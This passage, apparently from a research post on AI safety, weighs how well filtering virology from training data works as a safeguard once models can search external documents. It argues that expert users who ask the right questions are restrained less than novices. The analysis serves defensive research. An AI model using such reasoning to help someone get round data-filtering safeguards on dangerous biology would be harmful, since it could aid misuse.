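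### What this means for filtering

If asking the right question matters more than knowing the answer, a model loses little when its developer moves facts from the weights to an external store. That would be encouraging for anyone who wants small models whose facts people can inspect and correct.

The same reasoning weakens the case for filtering training data as a safeguard, because withholding answers does less to restrain whoever can ask the right questions. A data store with restricted access would still help, because attackers couldn't query it.

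When a model can look things up, filtering its training data should hinder a novice more than an expert, provided that the model asks worse questions when it doesn't know the subject. An expert can choose the questions and use the model to find, read and compare documents, so the model needs to know less about the subject. A novice needs the model to work out what to ask and to notice when an answer is wrong.

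Whether filtering makes a model's questions worse depends partly on how much the filter removes. A precise filter leaves the model most of the background it needs to ask and read about viruses, while a broader filter would remove more of the concepts. Rathi and Radford's model trained with token removal described botulism as a new kind of cell, so it would start a search with a mistaken idea, but the first good page it found might correct that idea.

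Missing knowledge may harm a model's ability to judge search results more than its ability to search. BrowseComp answers are easy to check, but a wrong temperature in a laboratory procedure looks much like a right one. Even well-informed models were easily misled by irrelevant documents, and a model that had never read any virology would have less to check a document against. This suggests that filtering could make a searching model less reliable on the missing subject without necessarily stopping it from finding the right documents. Researchers could measure this effect by training a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one to search, then giving both the same library with some false documents in it.
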